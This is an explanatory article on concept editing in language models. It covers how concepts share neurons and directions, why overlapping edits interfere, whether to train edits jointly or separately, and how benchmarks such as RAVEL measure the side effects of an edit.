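# Training overlapping concepts together so that editing one leaves the others unchanged

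## What does it mean for concepts to share neurons?

Concept editing means deliberately changing a trained neural network so that it treats one concept differently. An editor might want a language model to write with less anger or to stop stating an outdated fact. The edit can change the network's weights, which are the numbers set during training, or its activations, which are the numbers the network computes for each input. Networks usually represent several concepts with the same internal units, so either kind of edit often changes concepts other than its target. This unintended change is called interference.

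One proposed remedy is joint training, which uses a single objective to cover several overlapping concepts and includes the effect of each edit on the others. Separate training instead learns each concept's edit without reference to the others and combines the edits afterwards. The case for joint training draws on research into how networks represent concepts, how to steer models and how to rewrite stored facts, rather than on one founding paper, and papers differ in what they train jointly. The whole case rests on the observation that concepts share neurons, which is easy to confirm but supports little by itself.

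### Neurons, directions and subspaces

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how neural networks work internally, describes this list as a shared channel, the residual stream, to which every layer adds two contributions. The first comes from an attention module, which moves information between token positions. The second comes from a feed-forward block, which processes each position separately. It multiplies the list by one weight matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to get back to the original size.

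Researchers usually use "neuron" to mean one of the numbers in the middle of a feed-forward block, which is one coordinate of that layer's activations. The smallest GPT-2 model has 3,072 neurons in each block. A layer's activation space is the vector space with one axis per coordinate, so the layer's activations for each input are one point in that space.

A made-up layer with two neurons is enough to show how concepts fit in. Suppose the layer represents "the text is French" along the direction (0.8, 0.6) and "the text is angry" along (−0.6, 0.8). Both directions have length 1. An input that is French to strength 5 and angry to strength 5 then produces

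5 × (0.8, 0.6) + 5 × (−0.6, 0.8) = (1, 7).

The second neuron has the value 7, of which 3 comes from French and 4 from anger. It is a polysemantic neuron, one that responds to several unrelated concepts. Nobody could work out from the 7 alone how French or how angry the text is, but they could by taking the dot product of the whole activation with each concept's direction: 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 7 = 5 for French, and −0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 7 = 5 for anger. A vector used this way is called a readout direction, and a vector added to the activation to change a concept is called an edit vector.

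In the toy layer, the same vector describes how a concept shifts the neurons and serves as its detector. In a real model these two vectors can differ, because a good detector also has to discount noise. For example, a concept might raise each of two neurons by 1 on average, while unrelated fluctuations have a variance of 1 in the first neuron and 4 in the second. If the neurons vary independently, the standard statistical method for separating two classes divides each average shift by that neuron's variance, which gives (1, 0.25). The detector therefore weights the first neuron four times as heavily as the second, although the concept shifts both equally.

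Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested whether the best direction for reading a concept is also the best for changing it. They built a continuous range of directions from the noise-adjusted detector to the plain difference between class averages, and tried each one for reading and changing truthfulness and sentiment in three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. They compared the directions at strengths that disturbed neutral text equally, so that none could win by pushing harder. The best direction for reading differed from the best for changing in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. Changing worked better nearer to the difference of averages, but the exact best point was less stable. For sentiment, an intermediate direction beat the difference of averages by 27 to 56%, but the gain shrank or vanished when they matched the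 texts used for reading and changing. Two concepts can therefore appear independent when measured with detectors, even though the vectors that change them interfere with each other.

Some concepts need more than one direction. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists several, including the days of the week, which two language models arrange in a circle. A circle requires a plane, which is a kind of subspace. A subspace is a set of directions, closed under addition and scaling, that together carry a concept. Following a 2024 paper by Park and colleagues, the survey also separates three claims that people conflate when they call a concept "linear": the differences between matched examples (such as king and queen) all lie in one subspace, a linear detector can measure the concept, and adding a vector can change it. Park and colleagues proved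 that a suitable choice of geometry unifies the three claims, but only for a model's last layer, and most editing happens in earlier layers.

### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

The French and anger directions in the toy layer are at right angles, since 0.8 × (−0.6) + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0. They are what you get if you take a layer with French on one neuron and anger on the other and rotate it by about 37 degrees. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) make the same point with a 45-degree rotation in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. After the rotation, every neuron responds to both concepts, but the directions do not overlap, no information is lost, and rotating back puts each concept on its own neuron again. The choice of axes therefore affects whether neurons look polysemantic, but not whether two directions overlap.

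A layer in superposition stores more features than it has dimensions. (Researchers use "feature" for whatever the network represents, whether or not it matches a human concept.) A space has only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, so some of the features' directions must overlap. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives an example with three colours in two neurons: red at (1, 0), green at (−1/2, √3/2) and blue at (−1/2, −√3/2). Adding one unit of red lowers the readouts of green and blue by half a unit each. Shi and colleagues take their definition of superposition from *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026), which also requires that a single decoder can recover every feature to a stated accuracy.

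Polysemantic neurons are poor evidence of superposition, because they can also arise without it. Barez and colleagues cite 2024 work by Lecomte and co-workers in which neurons became polysemantic even though there were enough of them to give each feature its own. This weakens the objection that a network has no reason to learn the rotated arrangement because the nonlinear function in a feed-forward block acts on each neuron separately, which makes the neuron axes special. Barez and colleagues agree that the axes are special there, though not in the residual stream.

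Concepts that share neurons can still be edited separately. Halving the second neuron in the toy layer changes the activation from (1, 7) to (1, 3.5), which lowers the French readout from 5 to 2.9 and the anger readout from 5 to 2.2. Subtracting three units of the anger direction from the original activation instead gives (2.8, 4.6), which lowers anger to 2 and leaves French at 5, even though both concepts still use both neurons. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) argues that editing one feature inevitably perturbs others, but that argument concerns features that compete for the same directions and does not apply to features that only share neurons.

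I would not be safe to run the argument in reverse, though, and infer that perpendicular directions make separate edits harmless.

Perpendicularity at one layer describes only linear readouts at that layer, and later layers apply nonlinear functions that can mix the two concepts again. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) describes the ideal case in which steering has no side effects. The concepts must be able to vary independently, and their directions must be perpendicular under an inner product that reflects cause and effect in the model, which may differ from the ordinary dot product. Finding two nearly perpendicular directions also doesn't prove much because, as Lee and colleagues point out, even random directions are nearly perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions.

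### Overlap that comes from shared words

Some of the overlap that researchers measure may come from shared words rather than limited capacity. A neuron that is active for both the lender and riverside meanings of "bank" could be storing two unrelated concepts, or it could be responding to the word itself. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (Ait Hou and Hwa, 2026) tries to tell these cases apart by measuring how similar feed-forward activations are at a target word in pairs of sentences. The pairs cover all four combinations of same or different word and same or different meaning. The study covered 407 ambiguous nouns and verbs, 251 of which had a usable synonym, and nine models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters.

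In all nine models, the same word with a different meaning produced more overlap than a different word with the same meaning. In the largest, LLaMA-2-70B, the average similarities were 0.117 and 0.076. Ait Hou and Hwa summarise the gap as a ratio:

(same word, different meaning − different word, same meaning) ÷ (same word, same meaning − different word, different meaning).

A ratio above 0 means word form contributes more than meaning, and a ratio of 1 means word form accounts for the whole range. In GPT-2, the ratio fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last. For neurons that a standard score marks as polysemantic, about 57% of the activating input pairs shared a word form, though this figure applies only to inputs with ambiguous words.

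It is less clear how much of this overlap the network itself creates. The ratio was already 0.71 in GPT-2's raw token embeddings, before any layer processed them. It was slightly higher in the first feed-forward block and fell to 0.63 in the second. Plausibly, the model receives the word form with its input and computes the meaning gradually, so there would be more of this overlap when editing early layers than late ones.

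For editing, it is useful to separate neurons whose activity differs strongly between two senses of a word (sense-selective) from those whose activity hardly differs (sense-blind). Ait Hou and Hwa applied this division to ROME, a method that changes a stored association by rewriting a weight matrix in a feed-forward block. They edited the model's prediction for one sense and checked the damage to the other. Selectivity was 0.519 when the edit could use all neurons, 0.540 with only the sense-selective ones, and 0.512 with only the sense-blind ones. The improvement of 0.021 over using all neurons is small but statistically significant (p = 0.002).

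Their experiments on removing neurons gave similar but noisier evidence. Removing neurons selective for one sense of a word in GPT-2 raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 0.55 on sentences with that sense and lowered it by 0.10 on sentences with the other. Removing an equal number of random neurons lowered perplexity by 0.64 and 0.32 on the same two sets of sentences, so the 0.55 increase is weak evidence by itself. Removing the neurons for the second sense gave a much clearer result, raising perplexity by 2.62 on that sense and 0.10 on the other.

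Ait Hou and Hwa do not deny that genuine superposition exists. But when two concepts overlap because they share a word, an editor can partly protect one while editing the other by leaving the word-form neurons unchanged, without having to train the two edits together.

### Kinds of edit

Five operations recur in the literature. With h for the activation, they are:

- Scaling a neuron multiplies one coordinate of h by a chosen number, which affects every concept that uses the coordinate.
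- Adding a steering vector replaces h with h + kv, where v is the edit vector and k sets the strength. The weights stay as they were.
- Projecting out a direction u of length 1 replaces h with h − (u·h)u, so that the readout along u becomes zero. In the toy layer, projecting out anger turns (1, 7) into (4, 3), which leaves French at 5.
- Swapping a subspace, or interchange intervention, replaces the part of h that lies in a subspace with the corresponding part from another input. The rest of h stays in place.
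- Changing weights alters how the network computes, and so can affect every later input that uses those weights.

Han, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unified Paradigm of Concept Editing in Large Language Models*, divide such methods into edits of the weights and edits of the residual stream. They class neuron scaling as a weight edit. A feed-forward block multiplies each neuron's activation by one column of its second matrix, so halving a neuron's activation has the same effect as halving its column. Their other weight edit was fine-tuning that matrix. For the residual stream, they tested steering vectors and sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder rewrites activations as a sparse sum of many learned feature directions, and the editor sets the strength of one feature by hand. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) also treats steering as an alternative to weight changes, and as a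 causal intervention on the model.

Han and colleagues used all four methods to strengthen six emotions in the output of Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-2B, with GPT-4 judging the results. At a middle layer of Llama-3-8B, the sparse autoencoder succeeded on 98% of test items and the steering vector on 83%, compared with 34% for neuron scaling and 26% for fine-tuning. Han and colleagues acknowledge that their small, simple dataset may partly explain the fine-tuning result. At an early layer, they could not find emotion features in the autoencoder, while the steering vector succeeded every time. The scores measure whether the intended emotion grew stronger, but not whether the other five changed.

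On an example prompt, scaling "anger" neurons made the word "anger" about seven times as likely but its synonyms less than twice as likely. The autoencoder edit made the synonyms about 220 times as likely. This fits the word-form finding, since searching for neurons that raise a word's probability may find neurons for the word rather than the concept.

Han and colleagues also compared which neurons each method had, in effect, changed. At a late layer of Llama-3-8B, the sets for the autoencoder and the steering vector overlapped by 66%, those for neuron scaling and fine-tuning by 6%, and every other pair by less than 3%. For the autoencoder and the steering vector, which both edit activations, they worked backwards to the neuron values that would have produced the edited residual stream, then ranked neurons by change relative to their current value. Neurons with values near zero will tend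 to rank high on this measure whatever the edit, which could account for part of the 66% overlap. The low figures are harder to explain away. Four methods aimed at the same emotion picked out largely different neurons, so anyone claiming that anger and fear share neurons needs to specify the method used to find them.

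## Why train overlapping concepts together rather than one at a time?

An editor can change two concepts independently even when they share every neuron, so shared neurons alone give no reason to train concepts together. The argument for doing so starts from overlapping directions instead. It has four premises:

1. A model often reads different concepts along directions that overlap.
2. If two readout directions overlap, the edit vector that changes one concept and leaves the other alone depends on both directions.
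3. Separate training finds each edit without using the other concepts' directions, so the edits usually interfere.
4. Joint training counts the interference in its objective, so it can find edits that interfere less.

Conclusion: editors should train overlapping concepts together.

The argument for training overlapping concepts together is spread across separate papers. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Nguyen and Leng, 2025) restates Park and co-workers' 2024 definition of a clean edit as one that makes the model more likely to express one concept without changing the probabilities of any concept that can vary independently of it. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) calls this property causal selectivity. Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) write in *MANCE* that removing one concept from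 a model's representations risks damaging the many correlated concepts that those representations also encode, but they don't conclude that the edits should be trained together.

### A worked example

Suppose a layer has two neurons, and the model reads concept 1 along u1 = (1, 0) and concept 2 along u2 = (0.6, 0.8). Both vectors have length 1, so their dot product, 0.6, is the cosine of the angle between them. Someone who knows only concept 1 would naturally raise it by adding u1. This raises the readout of concept 1 by 1, but also raises the readout of concept 2 by 0.6.

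The vector v1 = (1, −0.75) does better. Its dot product with u1 is 1, and its dot product with u2 is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × (−0.75) = 0, so it raises concept 1 by the same amount and leaves concept 2 unchanged. But you can't work out the −0.75 from u1 alone, because it depends on u2. If u2 were (0.6, −0.8), the right number would be +0.75.

The same calculation works for longer lists of concepts. Put the readout directions side by side as the columns of a matrix U. The matrix G = UᵀU then contains all their dot products with one another, and the columns of

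V = UG⁻¹

are the edit vectors. Each one raises its own concept by 1 and leaves every other concept on the list unchanged, because UᵀV = UᵀUG⁻¹ is the identity matrix. Mathematicians call these vectors the dual basis or reciprocal basis, and *Lecture Notes on Control System Theory and Design* (2020) introduces them alongside the same matrix of dot products. In the example, the formula gives v1 = 1.5625 u1 − 0.9375 u2 = (1, −0.75) and v2 = (0, 1.25). The readouts don't have to be perpendicular for this to work. It is enough that none of them is a weighted sum of the others.

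The correction makes the edit longer. For two readouts of length 1 with cosine c, each edit vector has length 1/√(1 − c²), which is 1.25 when c is 0.6 and about 3.2 when c is 0.95. A longer edit has a larger effect on concepts that aren't on the list. Its expected squared effect on a randomly chosen readout grows with the square of its length, so at a cosine of 0.95 that effect is about ten times as large as without the correction. At the same cosine, if the editor's estimate of u2 is slightly off, the edit can shift concept 2 by up to about 3.2 times the length of the error.

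If we add a third concept, which the model reads along (0, 1), the original edit u1 leaves it unchanged but v1 lowers it by 0.75. Every edit that raises concept 1 by 1 has the form (1, t). It changes concept 2 by 0.6 + 0.8t and concept 3 by t, and no value of t makes both changes zero. The sum of the two squared side effects is smallest at t ≈ −0.29, which raises concept 2 by 0.37 and lowers concept 3 by 0.29. The sum is then 0.22, compared with 0.36 for u1 and 0.56 for v1. By this measure, v1, which corrects only for concept 2, is worse than u1, which corrects for neither concept.

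*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* also uses three independent concepts in two dimensions as its counterexample to steering without side effects. Real layers have thousands of dimensions, so a short list of named concepts will rarely outnumber them, although a model may represent far more features than anyone lists.

### Do the premises hold?

The second premise follows from algebra, at least when effects are linear. The other premises depend on how real models and training methods work.

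Evidence for overlap often comes from counting shared neurons. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) located the neurons that respond to each of 40 concepts in Stable Diffusion 1.4, an image generator. Some pairs of concepts from different categories shared up to 71% of all the neurons that responded to either concept. *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning* (2026) reports a smaller overlap between "Cat" and "Cat on a Table", which share 7 neurons and have 17 and 20 of their own. These counts are a good reason not to delete the shared neurons, but they don't show whether the concepts' directions overlap.

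Changing one concept and measuring what else changes is more informative. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated sentences that varied in voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. For each value of these concepts, such as "past tense" or "science", they found the sparse-autoencoder feature in a middle layer that influenced it most. They set that feature to five times its maximum and used detectors at the last layer to measure what changed. Their selectivity score divides the change in the target by the summed changes in the values of all the other concepts. For two standard kinds of autoencoder, the score averaged between 0.25 and 0.32 in two small language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, so the side effects added up to roughly three or four times the intended effect.

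When Mueller and colleagues steered two features at once, the combined effect was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects (R² between 0.93 and 1.00). They infer that the features interfere even though they act on separate subspaces. If so, a list of overlapping directions would miss some of the concepts that an edit disturbs. But additive effects alone don't show that the subspaces are separate, because the effects of u1 and u2 in the toy layer also add exactly, and those two directions overlap. The result does suggest that the effects were close to linear.

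The third premise is the weakest, because an edit can account for other concepts without anyone naming them. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) objects to the common practice of adding a detector's direction to an activation. It calls this a "basic type mismatch", because a detector is for measuring activations, not for moving them.

Their alternative, dual steering, works at the last layer, where the model converts an activation λ into next-token probabilities. Each token has a vector, and φ(λ) is the average of these vectors, weighted by the tokens' probabilities. Dual steering moves φ(λ) along the detector's direction, then finds the activation that produces the new average. Park and colleagues prove that this procedure reaches the closest activation with the desired detector score, whenever a closest one exists. The closest activation is the one that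 changes the next-token probabilities least, as measured by KL divergence. If the concept also separates cleanly from everything else, so that probability can move from "father" to "mother" without changing the probability of "friend", the same activation also best preserves the rest of the distribution.

In an example with Gemma-3-4B, ordinary steering toward a third-person verb gave probability to the unrelated word "to" along the way. Dual steering moved probability directly from words like "maintain" to words like "maintains". It uses the model's own output probabilities in place of the other concepts' directions, so the editor needs only one detector. But the proof applies only to representations that feed directly into such probabilities, so it doesn't cover edits in earlier layers.

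Another option is to learn each concept separately and correct the result afterwards. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) estimates one steering direction for giving in to unsupported pushback and another for updating for a good reason, two behaviours that are easy to confuse. It then subtracts from the yielding direction the part that lies along the updating direction. With the toy readouts, the same subtraction gives u1 − 0.6 u2 = (0.64, −0.48), a shorter vector that points the same way as v1. For two concepts, separate learning followed by one subtraction can therefore match the joint solution if the estimated directions are the ones the model reads. The study presents its version as a preliminary exploration and tests it on a single benchmark.

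### If the directions are known, why train anything?

The main objection to the argument is that it doesn't establish a need for training, only for information. If effects are linear and the editor knows the readout directions, V = UG⁻¹ gives the edits in one step, and training could at best produce the same edits.

Research on concept erasure gives this objection its strongest support. Concept erasure aims to change activations so that no linear detector can find a given concept. *LEACE* (2023) gives a small example in which one neuron holds a random value of +1 or −1, and a second neuron holds the same value plus the concept, which is also +1 or −1. Setting the second neuron to zero erases the concept and moves the activations by a mean squared distance of 2. Overwriting the second neuron with a copy of the first erases the concept just as completely, but the distance is only 1 because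 the copy keeps the value the two neurons shared.

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, add a second concept that the edit must protect. Their method, SPLICE, multiplies the activations by a matrix P that satisfies two conditions:

PΣ_xz = 0 and PΣ_xy = Σ_xy.

Here Σ_xz contains the covariances between the activations and the concept to remove, and Σ_xy contains those between the activations and the concept to keep. Of all the matrices that meet both conditions, SPLICE finds the one that changes the activations least. It uses a formula to do this, so it can handle both concepts together without iterative training. The formula works as long as the directions to remove and the directions to keep have none in common.

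Holstege and colleagues also prove that protecting the second concept sometimes makes no difference. If someone refits a linear classifier without regularisation after the erasure, every projection that removes the same directions leads to the same predictions. The protection matters when the later parts of the model stay frozen, as they usually do in editing.

The additive effects that Mueller and colleagues found also support the objection. An editor could steer each feature once, record how far every concept moved, and invert the resulting table instead of G. This would also require each effect to grow in proportion to the edit's strength, which the test on pairs doesn't establish.

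#### Unknown directions

In practice, editors estimate readout directions from examples. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) warns that a direction estimated from a limited set of contrasting examples can pick up other factors that happen to occur with the concept. Word pairs have a similar problem. Nguyen and Leng point out that "king" and "queen" differ in gender, but also in their first letter and their place in a deck of cards.

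An accurate detector may not follow the direction the model uses, and Sadeghi and Becker found that the best detector was almost never the best edit vector. If the directions are wrong, even an exact solution to the equations protects the wrong thing. Training can avoid this problem by measuring each edit's effect on the model's output, so the objective doesn't include readout directions, but it still needs examples of every concept it should protect.

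Neither approach can account for concepts that nobody has thought of. Avitan and colleagues regard this as the normal case, since the other concepts are "usually unknown" and the editor can't easily write constraints for them. Their solution, which doesn't involve joint training, is to keep each edit within the region that activations from natural inputs occupy. They hypothesize that such edits do less damage to whatever else the activations encode. They report that adding this step to earlier erasure methods removed more of the target concept with little harm to the other concepts they checked.

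#### Nonlinear later layers

An edit that changes only one concept at one layer can still change others at the next. Suppose a later neuron adds the readouts of concepts 1 and 2, subtracts 1, replaces any negative result with zero, and adds its output to concept 2. On an input where concept 1 starts at 0 and concept 2 at 0.5, this neuron outputs 0. After v1 raises concept 1 to 1, it outputs 0.5, which doubles concept 2. On an input where both concepts start at 0, the same edit has no side effect. To keep concept 2 at 0.5 on the first input, the edit would also have to lower it by 0.25 in advance, but on the second input it would have to leave concept 2 alone. No fixed vector does both. Training on many inputs can find a good compromise or learn an edit that varies with the input.

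Even if concepts are linear, the effect of a steering vector may vary between inputs. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* treats the change that a particular text needs as a sum of contributions from many concepts. A steering vector averaged over many texts differs from that change, and the difference can help or hinder steering depending on the text's mix of concepts. According to the paper, knowing the needed change isn't enough to predict which will happen, because different mixes can add up to the same change. Training several fixed steering vectors together wouldn't solve this, because each vector would still be the same for every text.

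#### A representation that can change

The formula takes the readouts as fixed. In the toy layer, where their cosine is 0.6, a clean edit must therefore have length 1.25. Solving for edit vectors in a finished model can only work around this overlap, but training the model itself might remove it. The model might learn to read concept 2 along (0, 1), and then u1 would be a clean edit of length 1. This is the clearest case for training, but also the most demanding, because the model has to keep performing its original task while its representation changes.

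### Three meanings of "train together"

The phrase "train together" covers three different claims. Each is about changing a different part of the system and must be compared with a different alternative, so each needs separate evidence.

Some methods learn several edits jointly while the language model stays frozen. *Resilient Multi-Concept Steering in LLMs via Enhanced Sparse "Conditioned" Autoencoders* presents one called M-SCAR, which trains one sparse autoencoder and ties some of its features to chosen concepts, such as toxicity and style. The objection from algebra is strongest for these methods. A fair test would compare the jointly learned edits with edits learned separately and then corrected for overlap, because beating uncorrected edits would show only that the correction matters.

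**Solving for several weight changes jointly.** This often involves no training in the usual sense. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections*, describe an earlier method for image generators called Unified Concept Editing. It chooses a new weight matrix W by minimising a single sum:

Σ ‖Wc − W₀c*‖² over concepts to erase + Σ ‖Wc − W₀c‖² over concepts to preserve.

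W₀ is the original matrix, c is the vector that represents a concept in the prompt, and c* is the vector of a harmless substitute. A formula gives the minimum of the sum, but some terms can still be above zero. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the vectors' overlap meets a certain condition, a preserved concept must change at least a certain fraction as much as the erased one.

As a toy example, suppose the vector to erase is (1, 0) and the vectors to preserve are (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1). The erased concept then receives 82% of the intended change, and the preserved ones receive 30% and −24% of it. If (0.6, 0.8) is the only vector to preserve, the same formula erases the target fully and leaves the preserved concept unchanged.

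Zhang and colleagues replace the second sum with a requirement that the weight change have no effect on the preserved vectors. In the toy case, this gives the same result with one preserved vector but rules out every edit with two, because the two span the whole plane. When the preserved vectors leave too little room for an edit, we have to either let preserved concepts move or give up the edit.

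One approach reshapes the activation space by training concepts together with the model's main task, though not necessarily with each other. *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations* (Fraser and Wielopolski, 2025) adds terms to the training objective that pull labelled examples of a concept toward a direction or subspace chosen in advance. The method needs labels for fewer than 0.1% of the examples per concept, and the positions of the remaining concepts emerge during training.

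*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a language model whose parameters include a learned vector for each concept. The model uses these vectors to make predictions, so nobody has to estimate a concept's direction after training. To steer toward several concepts at once, the method adds their vectors and rescales the sum. This doesn't correct for overlap, so the edits can still interfere with each other unless training has already separated the vectors.

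"Joint training" also has an unrelated meaning in work on concept bottleneck models, which predict human-named concepts and then compute an answer from those predictions. There it means training the two stages at the same time. The Alignment Forum post *universality and hidden information in concept bottleneck* reports that interventions on the predicted concepts work much worse after joint training than after training the stages in sequence. The post attributes this to joint training widening the gap between what a concept means to people and how the model responds to the neuron that stands for it.

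## How can one tell whether an edit disturbed another concept?

A fair comparison of joint and separate training requires measuring both whether an edit changed its target and whether it left other concepts alone. Neither measure is enough by itself, because an edit that does nothing has no side effects and an edit that overwrites everything always changes its target.

### The RAVEL test

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, built a dataset for this purpose out of entities that each have several attributes. It covers five types of entity:

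| Entity type | Entities | Attributes | Prompt templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 3,552 | country, continent, language, latitude, longitude, time zone | 150 |
| Nobel laureate | 928 | award year, birth year, country of birth, field, gender | 100 |
| Verb | 986 | definition, past tense, pronunciation, third-person singular | 60 |
| Physical object | 563 | biological category, colour, size, texture | 60 |
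| Occupation | 799 | duty, gender bias, industry, work location | 50 |

Each template is a prompt for one attribute of an entity, as in "Paris is in the continent of". Other prompts, taken from Wikipedia, mention an entity but don't call for any of its attributes. The test only makes sense for facts the model can recall, so for Llama2-7B the dataset is reduced to 2,800 entities and a subset of the templates, on which the model answers 94 to 97% of prompts correctly.

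The edit in RAVEL is an interchange intervention, the subspace swap described earlier. Suppose someone thinks that a certain subspace carries a city's continent. They run the model on "Paris is in the continent of" and, at the last token of "Paris", swap in that subspace's part of the activation from "Tokyo is a large city". If P is the matrix that projects onto the subspace and I is the identity matrix, the new activation is

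h_new = (I − P)h_Paris + P h_Tokyo.

If a subspace encodes only a city's continent, replacing Paris's value there with Tokyo's should make the model answer "Asia" when asked for Paris's continent, but the model should still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French". Huang and colleagues prefer such swaps to arbitrary changes because the model computes the swapped-in value for a real input. The combination may still be new to the model, since no real city has Tokyo's continent and Paris's other attributes.

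To define the scores, let E be the original entity, E′ the entity that supplies the swapped part, and k the number of attributes. For an edit aimed at attribute A, let y_B be the model's answer to a prompt about attribute B after the swap. Then

Cause(A) = Pr[y_A = A(E′)]

Isolation(A) = (1/(k − 1)) × Σ Pr[y_B = B(E)], summed over every attribute B other than A

Disentangle(A) = ½ × (Cause(A) + Isolation(A)).

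Suppose an edit to the continent succeeds on 80% of prompts, so Cause is 0.8. It leaves the language unchanged on 90% of prompts and the latitude unchanged on 60%. Isolation is then (0.9 + 0.6)/2 = 0.75, and the Disentangle score is (0.8 + 0.75)/2 = 0.775. An equally successful edit that left each attribute unchanged on 75% of prompts would get the same score, so the score doesn't show how badly the first edit damages latitude. When more attributes are averaged, damage to one of them lowers the score less. A city has five attributes besides the target, so an edit that completely ruined one but left the other four unchanged would still get an Isolation score of 0.8.

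### Scores near one half

The Disentangle score is the average of the Cause and Isolation scores, so an edit that does nothing can score the same as one that changes every attribute. An edit that does nothing has a Cause score of 0 and an Isolation score of 1, which gives a Disentangle score of 0.5. Replacing the whole activation would also score 0.5 if it carried over every attribute of the second entity, because its Cause score would be 1 and its Isolation score 0.

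Both failures occur in practice. One method that Huang and colleagues tested learns which neurons to swap. When they aimed it at the birth year of Nobel laureates it had not seen in training, it left 98.6% of answers about other attributes unchanged but transferred the birth year only 0.3% of the time. Another method swaps mostly the directions along which activations vary most. When aimed at the past tense of verbs, it transferred the tense 95.3% of the time but left only 4.6% of the other answers unchanged. Averaging each method's two scores gives 49.5% for the first and 50.0% for the second.

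Replacing the whole activation in Llama2-7B scored lower than the ideal case, at 40.5% on new entities and 39.5% on new prompt templates. The replacement is the same whichever attribute is targeted, so the Cause and Isolation scores add up to roughly the share of answers that match one entity or the other. Their sum is about 80%, which suggests that about a fifth matched neither. An edit can spoil an answer without transferring the other entity's attribute, and neither score distinguishes such an answer from one that matches the wrong entity.

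Reporting Cause and Isolation separately easily avoids the problem with the average, and reporting each attribute separately is better still. Huang and colleagues do this for cities, with a grid that shows how often an edit to each attribute changes each of the others. For example, swapping the continent subspace changes the time zone 62% of the time. Some of this is expected, because time zones such as "Europe/Moscow" begin with the name of a continent.

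### Two benchmarks that adapted RAVEL

In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) adapted the test to compare sparse autoencoders. They used three attributes of cities (country, continent and language) and three of Nobel laureates (country of birth, field and gender). For each attribute, they trained a mask that selects which autoencoder features to swap. Half the training examples were Cause and half were Isolation, so each mask was trained both to change its own attribute and to limit side effects on the others. They did not train the edits for different attributes together.

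An autoencoder reproduces activations imperfectly, and Karvonen and colleagues put its reconstruction back into the model without adding the part it missed. (Adding that part often lowered the Disentangle score by about 0.02.) Poor reconstruction can therefore lower Isolation even if the swap itself leaves other concepts unchanged, a problem that a plain subspace swap avoids. An evaluator could measure the effect of reconstruction separately by also running the model on the reconstruction without any swap.

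SAEBench also includes a faster test, called Targeted Probe Perturbation, that works on stored activations. It sets the features most relevant to one class to zero, then measures how much the accuracy of every class's detector falls. An autoencoder scores well if each class's features mainly affect that class's own detector. The test shows how editing each class affects every detector without running the language model again. However, it only measures what detectors can extract from the activations, which can differ from what changes the model's output, as Sadeghi and Becker's results suggest.

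The other adaptation is in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025). It uses the country, continent and language of cities, and its only score is the share of swaps after which the model gives the expected answer. Half of the prompts are about the attribute that the edit targets and half are about another, so the score, like the Disentangle score, gives equal weight to changing the target and preserving the other attributes.

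MIB has the same weakness. In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, replacing the whole activation scored between 45 and 53% averaged over layers, and between 53 and 62% at the best layer. A method that scores 60% at its best layer in MIB may therefore not have separated any attributes. Both benchmarks also check fewer attributes than the original dataset, so an edit to a city's continent could change its latitude without affecting the score.

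### Side effects among concepts that vary freely

The attributes of a real city depend on one another, so when editing one changes another, it is hard to tell whether the edit was imprecise or the facts belong together. Mueller and colleagues avoided this problem in *From Isolation to Entanglement* by generating sentences from a grammar in which voice, tense, sentiment and subject area can vary freely. "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings", for example, is active, present, positive and about science. The grammar produced 382,459 sentences for training and 1,007 for testing.

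They could also control how often two concepts occurred together. In the main experiments, they varied the correlation between positive sentiment and science from 0 to 1 by selecting more sentences that contained both. This changed only the training data for the autoencoders and detectors. The language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, stayed frozen. If an autoencoder learned from data in which sentences about science were nearly always positive, its science feature might also respond to positive sentiment.

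By the usual measures, the features looked well separated. Most helped to predict only one concept, although each concept was spread over many features, and a detector typically needed about ten of them to perform best. Ordinary detectors trained directly on activations performed well until the correlation exceeded about 0.5. Sparse shift autoencoders, which learn from the differences between pairs of activations, performed well even at a correlation of 1. From these results, Mueller and colleagues expected steering one feature to change mostly one concept.

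To test this, they steered the feature whose activation correlated best with each value, such as "past tense", and read the results with last-layer detectors. Besides the selectivity score described earlier, they computed a score called independence, which divides the effect of a concept's own edit by the summed effects on that concept of the edits aimed at other concepts. The averages were:

| Autoencoder | Correlation in its training data | Pythia-70M: independence | Pythia-70M: selectivity | Gemma-2-2B: independence | Gemma-2-2B: selectivity |
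|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| Top-K | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
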